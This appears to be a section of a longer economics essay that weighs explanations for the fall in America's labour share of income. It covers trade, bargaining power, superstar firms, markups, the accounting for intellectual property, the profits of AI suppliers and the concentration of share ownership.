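Economists have proposed many causes for the American decline, and several studies assign most of it to a single one.

Elsby and colleagues favour trade as the explanation for the fall in labour's share of income. They found that the share fell more in industries facing more competition from imports. They estimate that this competition could account for 3.3 percentage points of a 3.9-point fall over about 25 years, probably because companies moved the most labour-intensive work abroad.

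Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in 2020 that labour's share fell because workers lost bargaining power. Workers in profitable companies have earned more than similar workers elsewhere, partly because unions won them some of the profit. Stansbury and Summers estimate that this extra pay fell from 12% of non-financial corporations' net output in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s, enough to explain the whole fall in those companies' labour share. In this account, shareholders gained that income without any new technology or monopoly.

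David Autor and colleagues, also writing in 2020, found that labour's share had fallen mainly because sales shifted to very large, profitable companies that pay out little of their income in wages. Labour's share at the average company changed much less.

Drago Bergholt and colleagues (2022) tried to compare explanations for the decline in labour's share directly. They worked out what pattern each cause should leave in output, wages and profits, then looked for those patterns in American data. They found that automation was the main cause of the long-run decline and that rising markups mattered more after 2000. These findings depend on the assumed patterns being correct.

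| Proposed cause | Study | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper machines | Karabarbounis and Neiman | About half of the worldwide decline |
| Imports and offshoring | Elsby and colleagues | 3.3 points of a 3.9-point US fall |
| Weaker bargaining power | Stansbury and Summers | The whole fall in non-financial corporations |
| Growth of large companies with low labour shares | Autor and colleagues | More than the change within the average company |
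| Automation | Bergholt and colleagues | The largest long-run cause |

These estimates can't all be right, because they add up to far more than the whole decline. The studies cover different periods, and the causes overlap. A company that can move a factory abroad or buy robots has a stronger position in bargaining with a union, so separate studies of offshoring, automation and unions could each count the same lost pay.

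In 2019 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, divided the decline in labour's share of American income among five causes without double counting. It attributed 33% of the decline to booms in industries such as oil, mining and property, and 26% to depreciation, including the shift towards software and other assets that lose value quickly. Large companies and mergers accounted for 18%, automation for 12%, and globalisation and weaker bargaining power together for 11%. Bergholt and colleagues ranked automation first, so the question remains unsettled.

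Labour's share of national income would fall if spending moved from hospitals, which pay out much of their income in wages, to software companies, which pay out less, even if the share stayed the same in both industries. New York Fed economists found in Liberty Street Economics that such shifts explained almost none of the fall in any of three periods, the latest being 2019 to 2024. Labour's share fell within industries instead, which counts against the idea that technology companies lowered the national share simply by growing. But the analysis used only 14 broad sectors, so it would miss sales moving between companies in the same sector, such as from a small shop to Amazon, and it can't contradict Autor and colleagues.

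Recent profits also suggest several causes. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, compares profits in the second quarter of 2026 with those in 2019. Profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, but they also rose by 292% in chemicals, which includes drugs, and 590% in fossil fuels. Retailers' profits rose by 111%, about twice as fast as GDP before adjusting for inflation. Baker mentions concentrated markets, weaker unions, stronger patents and lower corporate taxes as possible reasons.

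The argument about knowledge could still be right even though most of the decline came before generative AI. Companies such as Mrs. Fields were already putting managers' know-how into software in the 1980s. Prakken of Haver Analytics thinks that early software that could act for people is a plausible explanation for the fall between 2000 and 2022. If so, AI would continue an older process. But the same years brought Chinese imports, a financial crisis and more lenient competition policy, so the timing doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

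### Studies of AI and the labour share

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Europe. In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (2025), Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini used patents to measure AI innovation in each region since 2000 and tested whether labour's share fell more where AI patents grew faster. They estimate that doubling a region's AI innovation lowers labour's share by 0.5% to 1.6%. The average share was 52%, so even the higher estimate is a fall of less than one percentage point.

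Workers with medium and high skills bore most of the losses, through lower wages. Low-skilled workers' wages fell too, but more of them found jobs, which partly offset the loss. This pattern fits premise 3 better than the usual account of robots, in which factory workers lose most. The study also found that a few dominant AI companies did not explain the result. This counts somewhat against premise 4, since it suggests that labour's share can fall without much exclusive ownership.

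However, patents show where people invented something, which may not be where companies use it. A region with many insurers that rent AI from California would appear to have no AI. Comparing regions also can't detect an effect that reaches every region equally, such as a fall in the price of translation across Europe. Most of the period predates generative AI, so the patents cover older methods such as image recognition and forecasting.

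Evidence on generative AI is less direct. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could easily affect, including software developers, teachers and accountants. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time on average. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in earnings or hours in any of the occupations two years after ChatGPT appeared, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

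Humlum and Vestergaard's results don't show whether labour's share fell, although economists usually read them as reassuring for workers. If workers produce 3% more in the same hours for the same pay, a labour share of 60% falls to about 58.3%. If they instead spend the saved time on breaks or on checking the chatbot's mistakes, output and profits don't rise, and the share stays the same. They measured time and pay but not employers' profits, so their results fit both cases. The study period also ended before companies began to use AI agents widely.

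American productivity figures give little sign of a large effect either. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent gains came before AI could have caused them. Hiring Lab reports that growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, slowed from 1.5% to 0.8% in 2025. So far, AI has raised output per worker mainly because companies have bought so much equipment and software for it. If machines and workers are complements, as most estimates suggest, more equipment per worker should raise labour's share.

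### How much could AI suppliers' profits explain?

Suppliers' profits roughly indicate how much income AI could have moved so far. American GDP is about $33 trillion, and nonfarm business produces 76% of it, or about $25.1 trillion. An 11-point fall in labour's share of that is worth about $2.8 trillion a year.

At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia earns a profit of $261 billion a year, by far the largest that anyone earns from AI alone. Anthropic's adjusted profit is about $10 billion a year on the same basis. The big cloud companies don't report their AI earnings separately. Doubling Nvidia's profit crudely allows for them and for other chip companies.

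The effect on labour's share depends on where the profit came from. If all of it would otherwise have been paid to workers, $261 billion in profit lowers their share by one percentage point. If the profit is income that wouldn't exist without AI, workers have lost nothing, and their share falls only because total income is larger.

| | Amount a year | Effect if it would have been pay | Effect if it is new income |
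|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's profit | $261 billion | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| Twice Nvidia's profit | $522 billion | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Fall in labour's share since 2000 | $2.8 trillion | 11 points | – |

Even on the least favourable assumptions, suppliers' profits equal less than a fifth of the fall in labour's share since 2000. The true fraction is probably smaller, because Nvidia sells chips worldwide and some of its profit doesn't belong in American GDP. However, using Nvidia's after-tax profit understates the fraction, because the labour share compares pay with income before tax.

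The comparison looks different over the past year alone, when growth in Nvidia's profits may explain between a third and three-fifths of the fall in labour's share. The share fell by about 0.9 points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, which is worth about $216 billion a year. Nvidia earned $31.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so its yearly profit has grown by about $134 billion. That growth could account for about 0.5 points of the fall if the money would otherwise have gone to pay, or 0.3 points if it is new income. However, part of Nvidia's income could come from gains on its investments, which GDP excludes. Higher prices and higher profits are compatible explanations here, because a company's profit rises when its prices rise faster than its costs.

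The largest omission from AI suppliers' accounts is what the companies that use AI save on wages. Suppose an industry's output is worth $1,000 million, of which $600 million is pay. Its companies use AI to cut the pay bill by $100 million and give an AI supplier $10 million, which is all that appears in the supplier's accounts. If the companies keep the other $90 million, labour's share of the combined income falls from 60% to 50%, assuming that the supplier employs hardly anyone. If competition makes them pass the $90 million on to customers, the combined income falls to $910 million and labour's share to 55%, but the owners gain almost nothing and the workers who lost their jobs may find others.

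Workers in American nonfarm business receive about $13.3 trillion a year. If their employers cut that by 2% and kept the money, profits would rise by about as much as Nvidia earns. Rogelberg cites a forecast by two Goldman Sachs analysts that AI will displace 6% to 7% of jobs while companies adopt it. If those jobs had average pay and nobody who lost one found another, labour's share would fall by three to four percentage points. However, the analysts also expect AI to create many new jobs.

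No published figures show how much income from AI has gone to the owners of data and models instead of workers. To measure this, researchers would need to follow companies' pay, profits and prices before and after they adopt AI, and compare them with those of similar companies that adopt it later. Without the price data, they couldn't tell savings that the owners keep from savings that reach customers.

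## Profits, intangible assets and market concentration

Income that workers lose could go to the owners of knowledge, to the people who finance machines, or to companies that have few competitors. National accounts don't separate these gains, because companies own most of their equipment, software and brands and so pay no rent that statisticians could record. Economists have to estimate what a year's use of those assets costs, and their conclusions about who gained depend heavily on that estimate.

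### Barkai's estimate of profit

Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, made the estimate for American non-financial corporations from 1984 to 2014. The calculation is

pure profit = value added − pay − taxes on production − (required return × value of capital).

The required return is the normal return on capital, including an allowance for depreciation. Barkai bases it on the returns that lenders and shareholders demand, and adjusts it for tax and expected changes in the price of the capital.

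In Barkai's example, a firm has office space worth $880,000 and laptops worth $70,000. The required return on the office space is 5%, or $44,000 a year. Laptops lose value quickly, so their required return is 41%, or $28,700. If the firm's value added is $500,000 and it pays its staff $360,000, its pure profit is $67,300, about 13% of value added.

Interest rates fell over those thirty years, and the required return fell with them. The table gives values from Barkai's fitted trend lines.

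| | 1984 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Return that investors demand | 11.3% | 6.3% |
| Required return, including loss of value and tax | 18.9% | 13.3% |
| Capital's share of value added | 32% | 25% |
| Pure profit's share of value added | −5.6% | 7.9% |

The increase in pure profit was worth more than $1.2 trillion in 2014, or $14,600 for each employee. Labour's share fell by 11% and capital's by 22%. Companies had 49 cents of capital costs for every dollar of pay in 1984 and 42 cents in 2014.

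If companies had mainly been replacing workers with machines, capital costs should have risen relative to pay. Barkai's result therefore counts against the claim that owners of ordinary machines took what workers lost. It is less clear evidence that owners of knowledge took it. Barkai values software and research at what they cost to produce, so if a program earns far more than a normal return on that cost, he counts the excess as pure profit. He counts the extra income of a cement company that has bought its only nearby rival the same way.

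### Profit, missing assets or a wrong required return

In *What to do with missing payments to factors of production*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018) weigh the three possible interpretations of unassigned income, each of which would mean that someone different received it.

| Reading | Who received the income | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It is profit | Owners of companies with market power | Prices that rise relative to costs, without attracting new competitors |
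| It is a return on assets that statisticians miss | Owners of brands, trained teams and business methods | Heavy past spending on these assets, and income that fades when the spending stops |
| The required return is wrong | Investors, as a normal reward for risk | Direct measures showing that investors demanded more for risk as interest rates fell |

Karabarbounis and Neiman find the interpretation of the unassigned share as profit the least convincing. When they extend the calculation back to 1960, the share is high in the 1960s and 1970s, falls sharply around 1980 and then slowly recovers to just below its earlier level. Barkai's series starts in 1984, near the low point. Taken literally, its first figure means that American corporations as a group failed to cover their costs that year, which suggests that the required return used for that year was too high. Rognlie also found that the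 net share of income going to capital outside housing fell and then rose over the post-war period, ending no higher than in 1948.

The unassigned share also moves almost exactly opposite to the interest rate. If that share were all profit, technology would have had to improve and worsen implausibly fast to explain how companies used their workers and machines.

Explaining the gap by unmeasured assets implies a steadier path for technology, but the stock of those assets at the start of the period would have to be implausibly large. Karabarbounis and Neiman therefore prefer the third explanation, that companies' true cost of capital didn't fall with government bond yields after 1980. They accept that this explanation needs direct evidence, and that nobody has explained why their estimate of the cost of capital is at a historic high around 1960.

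Barkai tested both alternatives to profit. Adding a missing asset to the accounts raises capital costs, but the spending on it counts as extra output, which offsets part of the effect on profit. Suppose the firm in Barkai's example also has trained staff and customer lists worth $200,000, with a required return of 30%, and spends $50,000 a year on them. Capital costs rise by $60,000 and value added by $50,000, so profit falls from $67,300 to $57,300, which is about 10% of value added.

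Existing estimates of spending on marketing, training and organisation explain about one percentage point of the 13.5-point rise in the profit share. For unmeasured assets to explain even half of the rise, companies would have needed at least $22 trillion of them in 2014, over 50% more than the value of all the buildings, equipment and intellectual property in the official figures. Those assets would also have had to lose no more than 10% of their value a year, while the software and research that statisticians measure lose about 22%.

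Barkai assumes that the extra return shareholders demand over government bonds for bearing risk stayed constant, and cites several studies that found it constant or falling. If it had risen by three percentage points over the period, the profit share would still have risen by ten points. By linear extrapolation from Barkai's figures, the extra return would have had to rise by eight or nine points, from 5% to nearly 14%, to explain the whole increase in the profit share. This doesn't rule out Karabarbounis and Neiman's interpretation, which also covers other costs of investing, such as difficulty in borrowing.

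Another objection to the profit reading is that higher markups should shrink labour's and capital's shares by the same percentage, but over the long run the unassigned share has mostly moved in the opposite direction to capital's share, while labour's share has stayed fairly steady. Benzell and colleagues suggest that unions used to win workers part of any extra profit, which kept labour's share stable. Since 1984, labour's share has tended to fall when the profit share rises, as we would expect if unions had grown weaker.

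The evidence after 1984 therefore suggests that profit rose at least somewhat, but the longer record makes it hard to call the present level unusual. An explanation based on software or data also has to account for profit in the 1960s, when companies had little of either.

### Counting research and software as investment

Labour's share can also fall because statisticians change their rules. Until 1999, American national accounts treated a company's spending on software as a running cost, like electricity. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, then began to count it as investment. In 2013 it did the same for research and for works such as films and books. It also applied both changes to earlier years.

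If a company has value added of 100 and pays wages of 70, including its researchers' wages, labour's share is 70% under the old rule. The new rule treats in-house research that cost 10 as a product worth 10 that the company made for itself, which raises value added to 110. The statisticians credit the whole increase to the owners, so labour's share falls to 63.6%, although nobody's pay has changed.

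Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, conclude that this rule explains the entire long-run decline of the American labour share. Figures for private industry from a 2019 version of the paper show how the rule has this effect. The labour shares below are employees' pay divided by value added, with no allowance for self-employment.

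| Private industry | 1947 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | $110 billion | $8,478 billion |
| Investment in software, research and artistic works | $2 billion | $829 billion |
| Pay as a share of value added, old rule | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| Pay as a share of value added, new rule | 51.1% | 49.8% |

The rule made little difference in 1947 because companies invested little in knowledge. By 2017, this investment added 5% to value added.

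Koh and colleagues call the decline an accounting phenomenon rather than an economic one. They question why owners should get all the income from research when workers often own part of the result. In early-stage American start-ups, founders and employees hold 52% of the shares on average, and official pay figures leave out some kinds of stock options. Wages make up about 59% of the cost of research. If labour received that fraction of the extra income in the example, its share would be 75.9 ÷ 110, or 69%. Applying this split to the whole economy removes the long-run decline.

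But the researchers' wages are already in the original 70. Crediting them with another 5.9 makes sense only if they own part of what they produced, perhaps because they took shares instead of higher pay. That may be true of a start-up's engineers, but a support agent whose chats trained a model usually owns no part of that model. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of research doesn't necessarily show who owns the results, though they reached a similar answer using data on share-based pay at listed companies.

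Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva (2025), in *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline in the Labor Share*, use the same national data to dispute Koh and colleagues' conclusion. Koh and colleagues fitted a straight line through many decades, which mixes a slow rise in research spending with a much later fall in labour's share. Barkai and colleagues find that labour's share has clearly fallen in recent decades under either rule. Koh and colleagues say that their explanation doesn't account for the shorter swings, including the peak around 2000 and the decline that followed.

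Barkai and colleagues base a second argument on depreciation. Software and research go out of date, so most new spending replaces what companies have lost. In 2017 depreciation equalled 86% of investment. At that rate, only 1.4 of the 10 invested in the example would be a net addition, and labour's share would be 69% instead of 63.6%. Barkai and colleagues find that, after subtracting depreciation from income, labour's share fell by about the same amount with or without the rule.

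The rule therefore matters for the long trend, but it doesn't explain the fall since 2000. Koh and colleagues also found that, under the official rule, the whole rise in capital's share comes from research, software and artistic works, while the share of income going to buildings and equipment has fallen. This fits the argument about knowledge. Research, software and artistic works grew from 8% of total investment in 1947 to 27% in 2017. However, the statisticians set the income from these assets equal to what companies spend on them each year, so the figures show that companies are putting much more money into knowledge, but not that it earns them more than it cost.

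Official figures may also miss some of the income from knowledge, because a company can transfer a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country much more easily than it can move a factory there. Fatih Guvenen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that counting profits shifted this way in the American accounts would make the fall in labour's share between 1987 and 2008 almost one percentage point larger.

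### Separating rents from intangible capital

Share prices can be used to estimate what knowledge earns without relying on how much companies spent on it. *Rents and Intangible Capital* (Crouzet and Eberly, 2023) examines why investment by American companies has been weak since about 1990, even though investors have valued them highly relative to their buildings and equipment, which should encourage them to build more.

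Companies with high share prices may invest little in physical assets because much of their value lies in intangible capital, such as software and business methods. Market power could also explain the low investment, since a company that charges high prices may lose by expanding. Crouzet and Eberly show that studying either explanation alone exaggerates its importance, because companies can also earn rents on their intangible capital.

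For example, investors might value a company at £300 million when its factories would cost £100 million to replace, which leaves a gap of £200 million. If rebuilding the company's software and methods would cost £120 million, the remaining £80 million is the value of future rents. Crouzet and Eberly's model divides rents in proportion to what each asset costs to use for a year. If that is 10% of replacement cost for factories and 30% for software and methods, which go out of date sooner, the model attributes about £17 million of the rents to the factories and £63 million to the software and methods.

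Using the national accounts, where intangible capital is mainly research, they attribute about 40% of the gap since 1990 to intangibles: 15 points to the ordinary value of the assets and 25 points to rents on them. The other 60% or so is rents on physical capital. When they add organisation capital, which includes business methods, and look only at listed companies, the two intangible parts reach two-thirds of the gap by 2015, and total rents as a share of value added are only about half as large.

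| Sector | Crouzet and Eberly's main explanation of the gap |
|---|---|
| Technology and health care | Rents on intangible capital |
| Consumer businesses | The ordinary value of intangible capital, once organisation is included |
| Services | Rents, with or without organisation |
| Manufacturing | The gap is small |

Premise 4 predicts rents on intangible capital, and by this estimate they made up between a quarter and a half of the gap before generative AI existed. Within manufacturing, technology and health care, industries where rents rose also tended to become more reliant on intangibles.

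The estimate is sensitive to how much organisation capital companies have. Nobody trades business methods separately, so economists infer their value from past spending on overheads such as management and marketing. Managers and engineers also hold some of that knowledge themselves, and can demand a share of the profits by threatening to leave. The gap measures the value of companies rather than income, so we can't use it to work out how much of the rents would otherwise have been wages.

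### Concentration, markups and profits

Public debate often treats market concentration as proof of large profits, but economists measure four different things.

| Measure | What it shows | American evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National concentration | How much of an industry's national sales a few firms make | The average share of the four largest rose from 30.6% in 1997 to 35.9% in 2012 in Barkai's 750 or so industries |
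| Local concentration | How much choice customers have where they live | Disputed |
| Markup | Price relative to the cost of one more unit | Estimates range from a large rise to little change |
| Pure profit | What remains after all costs, including capital | Up since 1984, but perhaps no higher than in the 1960s |

National and local concentration can move in opposite directions. If ten towns of equal size each have one independent bakery, each baker has 10% of national sales. If a chain then opens in every town and wins half the customers, it has 50% of national sales, but each town has two bakeries instead of one.

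Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter reported in 2021 that concentration had risen nationally and fallen locally across much of the American economy. David Autor, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen (2023) explained part of this pattern differently. They found that within a given industry and county, a few firms had come to account for more of both sales and jobs. Local concentration of employment fell overall because jobs moved from manufacturing, which has few local employers, to services, which have many.

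Markups bear more directly on premise 4, but they are harder to observe. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated them from the accounts of listed American companies. They found that the average markup, the percentage by which price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The typical company's markup hardly changed, while a minority of companies with high markups raised them further and gained sales.

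Their method uses the formula

markup = output elasticity × sales ÷ production costs,

where the output elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when the company uses 1% more of its production inputs. A company with an elasticity of 0.85, sales of 100 and production costs of 70 has a markup of 1.21. If its production costs fall to 53, the markup rises to 1.60.

James Traina objected in 2018 that this leaves out overheads, such as marketing and management. Suppose the same company spends 70 on production and 15 on overheads. It then automates its call centre and hires software engineers, so production costs fall to 53 and overheads rise to 32. Its total costs and profit stay the same, but its measured markup rises from 21% to 60%. When Traina included overheads in costs, most of the rise in markups disappeared.

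The disagreement is about whether a company has to spend more on overheads to sell more. Advertising spending often grows with sales, but the cost of writing a program doesn't. If overheads are mostly fixed, markups really did rise, and companies needed part of the increase to pay for their software and research, as in Romer's theory. De Loecker and colleagues estimated that profit after overheads and capital costs rose from about 1% of sales to 8%, a much smaller change than one would expect from the markups.

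Steve Bond and colleagues raised a more technical problem in 2021. Company accounts record revenue, not the number of units sold, so economists often can't tell whether a company produced more or just charged more. A company that maximises profit keeps adding inputs until the last pound spent brings in one pound of revenue. If economists measure how revenue, rather than output, responds to inputs, the formula therefore gives a markup of exactly 1, whatever the true markup is.

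Estimates of markups and profits also agree only about the later decades. Karabarbounis and Neiman point out that before 1980, markups in this line of research were roughly flat, while the unassigned income that Barkai calls profit was high and then collapsed.

### Large companies with low labour shares

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor and colleagues attribute the decline in the American labour share mainly to sales shifting towards large companies with low labour shares. Suppose one company pays 70% of its value added in wages and another pays 40%, and each has value added of 100. Together they pay 55%. If the second company triples in size, the combined share drops to 47.5%.

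Autor and colleagues suggest that globalisation and new technology helped the most productive companies win more sales. They found that this shift in sales did most to lower labour's share in the sectors where concentration rose most. They also found that productivity grew faster in industries that were becoming concentrated, and that similar patterns appeared in other countries.

In *The Microlevel Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, Kehrig and Vincent found that labour's share in manufacturing fell from 62% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the share at the typical plant rose by over three points. The overall decline came from plants whose labour share fell as they grew, rather than simply from faster growth at plants where it was already low. These plants charged higher prices than comparable ones, which suggests a rent, but their labour shares usually recovered within five to eight years.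 Lasting control of exclusive knowledge should have kept them low for longer.

Large companies could also have low labour shares without charging more than their costs. In the model of *Not a Typical Firm*, a company must pay a large sum up front to automate a task. A system that costs £5 million and saves £1 on each item is worth buying for a company that will sell ten million items, but not for one that will sell a million. When machines become cheaper, the large company automates and its labour share falls, even if it has no exclusive knowledge, while the typical company still relies on workers.

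Barkai took the opposite view, that weaker competition explains most of the decline. Across industries, a ten-point rise in the sales share of the four largest firms went with a fall of about 1.1 points in payroll as a share of sales. Applying that ratio to the actual rise in concentration predicts a fall of 0.84 points, close to the 0.81 that occurred. When Barkai compared percentage changes instead, the rise in concentration predicted only 33% to 40% of the decline.

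The prediction also fails where labour lost most, in industries whose products are traded internationally. Payroll there fell by 2.3 percentage points as a share of sales, and concentration predicts less than 0.2 of that. In other industries it fell by half a point, and concentration predicts twice as much. Barkai argues that if productivity were the real cause, the link between concentration and payroll's share should be just as strong in traded industries. But the census figures ignore imports, so they measure competition badly in those industries, and that alone could hide a link.

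Barkai also repeated the calculation without industries that do a lot of research, and the link between concentration and labour's share was just as strong. Whatever causes the link also operates in industries that do little formal research, although businesses there may still have valuable data or software.

Harrison studied several countries from 1995 to 2019 and found that technology and globalisation were important causes of falling labour shares. Market concentration had mixed effects, which depended on each country's institutions.

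### AI, data and market power

Software that companies write for their own use has probably helped the largest of them grow. James Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, found that this software accounts for most of the rise in American industry concentration, and that the top four firms in each industry gained most from it. A retailer's own stock-control system, for example, gives it an advantage because competitors can't buy the same system and have to build their own.

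The best-known evidence on AI itself comes from Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*. Few companies report what they spend on AI, so the researchers used employees' CVs and job advertisements to measure how many people with AI skills each company had. American companies that invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster in sales, employment and market value. Because fast-growing companies might simply hire more AI specialists, the researchers also used differences in companies' ties to universities that trained them, and got similar results.

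Babina and colleagues found that large companies gained most from AI, and that industries that invested more in it became more concentrated. But the growth came mainly from new products, and they didn't find that AI let companies produce the same sales with fewer people. If a company's sales and staff both grow by a fifth and pay per person stays the same, wages remain the same fraction of sales. These results support the idea that AI helps large companies grow, but provide little evidence that it moved income from those companies' workers to their owners.

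The study covers AI that specialists had to build, such as systems for forecasting demand. Small companies can now pay by the token to use a general model, which may weaken large companies' advantage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect AI to make firms larger, also note that research on concentration doesn't yet capture the most powerful AI.

Small companies already rely heavily on knowledge. In *The Intangible Gap*, Xiaolan, Zhang and Zhang (2026) find that small American firms invest disproportionately in intangible rather than physical capital, and that this difference from large firms has tripled since 2000. They stress that such investment is risky, with a few projects worth a great deal and many worth little. Intangibles can become more important to the economy without belonging only to giant companies.

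Jan Eeckhout and Laura Veldkamp (2022), in *Data and Market Power*, show why data has no single effect on markups. Better forecasts encourage a company to invest and grow, which can give it more power over prices. Better forecasts also reduce its risk, so it needs a smaller margin to protect against mistakes. The company can also shift production towards its most profitable products, which may raise its average markup even if it charges less for each product. A study measuring markups by company and one measuring them by product could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how the same data affects markups.

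More direct evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Margins could rise without any change in the number of stations in a market, so measures of concentration would not have shown the effect.

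The station owners made more money because their rivals had similar software, not because they had kept the software to themselves. Under Premise 4, income goes to owners who can exclude others, but AI could also move income from customers to companies by weakening competition between businesses that all use it.

### Rents or efficiency

A company can come to dominate a market because it is better than its competitors or because it has shut them out. If it is better, output should rise and prices should fall or stay level. If it has shut competitors out and is using its power over customers, prices should rise and output should fall.

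Sharat Ganapati (2021), in *Growing Oligopolies, Prices, Output, and Productivity*, compared American industries by how much their concentration changed between 1972 and 2012. Where concentration rose, productivity and output grew faster, and prices rose no more than elsewhere. The wage bill didn't change noticeably, so labour's share fell because companies produced more. This suggests that customers benefited but workers gained little.

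Steady prices don't prove that a company earns no rent. If its costs fall by 20% and its prices stay the same, customers are no worse off, but the company keeps the whole saving. It can be efficient and still earn a large rent, like the owner of the most fertile land in Ricardo's theory of rent.

Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found in 2019 that industries became concentrated in the 1990s as leading companies invested in intangible capital, grew more productive and competed harder on price. After 2000, they found, concentration came with higher prices, weaker investment and slower productivity growth, and the leading companies became harder to displace. Ganapati's study covers both periods, which may be why concentration looks benign on average. Most of the fall in labour's share came in the later period, when concentration seemed to reflect protection from competitors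 more than a reward for creating knowledge.

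## From company profits to household incomes

A shift of income from pay to profits makes household incomes more unequal only if a minority of households own the companies. Suppose the best-off tenth of households earn 30% of all pay, and capital's share of income rises from 40% to 50%. The effect on their share of total income depends on how much capital they own.

| | Top tenth's share of income before | After |
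|---|---|---|
| They own 82% of the capital | 51% | 56% |
| Every household owns the same amount | 22% | 20% |

If everyone owned an equal part of companies, a shift from pay to profit would make incomes more equal, because profit would be spread more evenly than pay. The 30% figure is invented, but the 82% figure is an estimate for American shares.

### Who owns American companies

In the second quarter of 2026, the wealthiest 10% of American households owned 88% of the shares and mutual funds that households hold outside pensions and retirement accounts. The next 40% owned 11% and the bottom 50% owned 0.6%, according to Federal Reserve figures that Liverance (2026) reports in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*. The top 1% owned $32.9 trillion, more than half of the total. Duprey (2026) notes in *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* that these figures include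 shares in both private and listed companies.

Most of this concentration predates generative AI. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows that households in the 50th to 90th percentiles owned 21.2% of shares in 2002 and 11.0% by mid-2019. That percentage has hardly changed since.

Pension savings spread ownership more widely. The richest 1% hold only about 12% of the money in defined-contribution pensions, where each worker has an individual account, according to the Federal Reserve's series for the 99th to 99.9th percentiles (2026) and its series for the top 0.1% (2026). But these accounts are too small to change overall ownership much. When Liverance adds shares in retirement accounts, the top tenth's share falls only from 88% to 82%. Traditional pensions instead promise a fixed income, so if AI shares soar, the gain goes mainly to the employer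 or taxpayers who would otherwise have to top up the fund.

Some of the inequality also reflects age, since a young nurse with no shares may own a fair number by retirement. Liverance calculates that 21.5% of all families were worth at least $1 million in 2025, compared with 32.3% of families headed by someone aged 55 to 64.

Foreigners own a large part of American companies too. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated in 2020 that foreign investors held about 40% of American corporate shares, retirement plans about 30% and taxable accounts about 25%. If those proportions still hold, and the top tenth own 82% of the shares that American households have, then of every $100 in dividends about $45 goes to the top tenth, $10 to all other Americans and $40 abroad. This calculation is rough because it mixes data from different years and treats traditional pensions like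 individual accounts, but it shows that a fall in America's labour share can raise incomes in other countries, such as Norway or Japan.

### Companies that most people can't buy

Most people can't buy shares in private companies. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that these companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. They attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets. Outsiders find it hard to judge a secret technology, and publishing the details would destroy some of its value, so companies with such technology prefer a few large investors who can investigate it properly.

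Anthropic was private until November 2026, so savers whose index funds buy its shares now pay a price that already includes the profits investors expect. But the public indirectly owns part of some private AI companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft, whose shares are publicly traded, held about 27% of it, and a non-profit foundation held about 26%.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reports that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%. Founders' stakes in technology companies could explain part of the difference, although the figures don't show those stakes separately.

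Incomes, by contrast, seem to have become slightly more equal so far. In the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), the middle family's income rose by 7% after inflation while average income fell by 6%. The survey covers income from the previous year, so it compares 2021 with 2024 and misses the latest AI profits. It also leaves out gains on unsold shares, which make up most of a founder's fortune.

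### An engineer paid in shares

An engineer who takes most of her pay in shares is both a worker and an owner. Suppose she joins an AI company for a salary of $250,000 and shares worth $1.2 million, which she receives in equal parts over four years. Soon after she joins, the share price triples. She then receives $900,000 of shares each year, which official statistics generally count as pay. If she keeps the shares, her dividends count as income from capital, and any further rise in the share price doesn't count as national income.

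If she leaves after two years, she keeps shares worth $1.8 million and forfeits another $1.8 million. The shares she would forfeit are best thought of as wages, since the company is paying her not to take what she knows to a rival. The shares she keeps are capital, and would keep earning returns even if she never worked again. A founder who received a tenth of the same company when it was worth nothing may have done similar work, but hardly any of the founder's fortune appears as pay.

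Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan (2023), in *Human Capitalists*, estimated how much this matters, using the shares that companies set aside for employees. They found that equity had come to make up almost 45% of the pay of highly skilled workers. Counting this equity as pay cuts the measured fall in labour's share since the 1980s by more than 60%. The correction may be too large where official pay figures already include some of those shares. Even if it is right, the extra pay went to people who were already well paid, rather than to workers such as support agents or boiler technicians.

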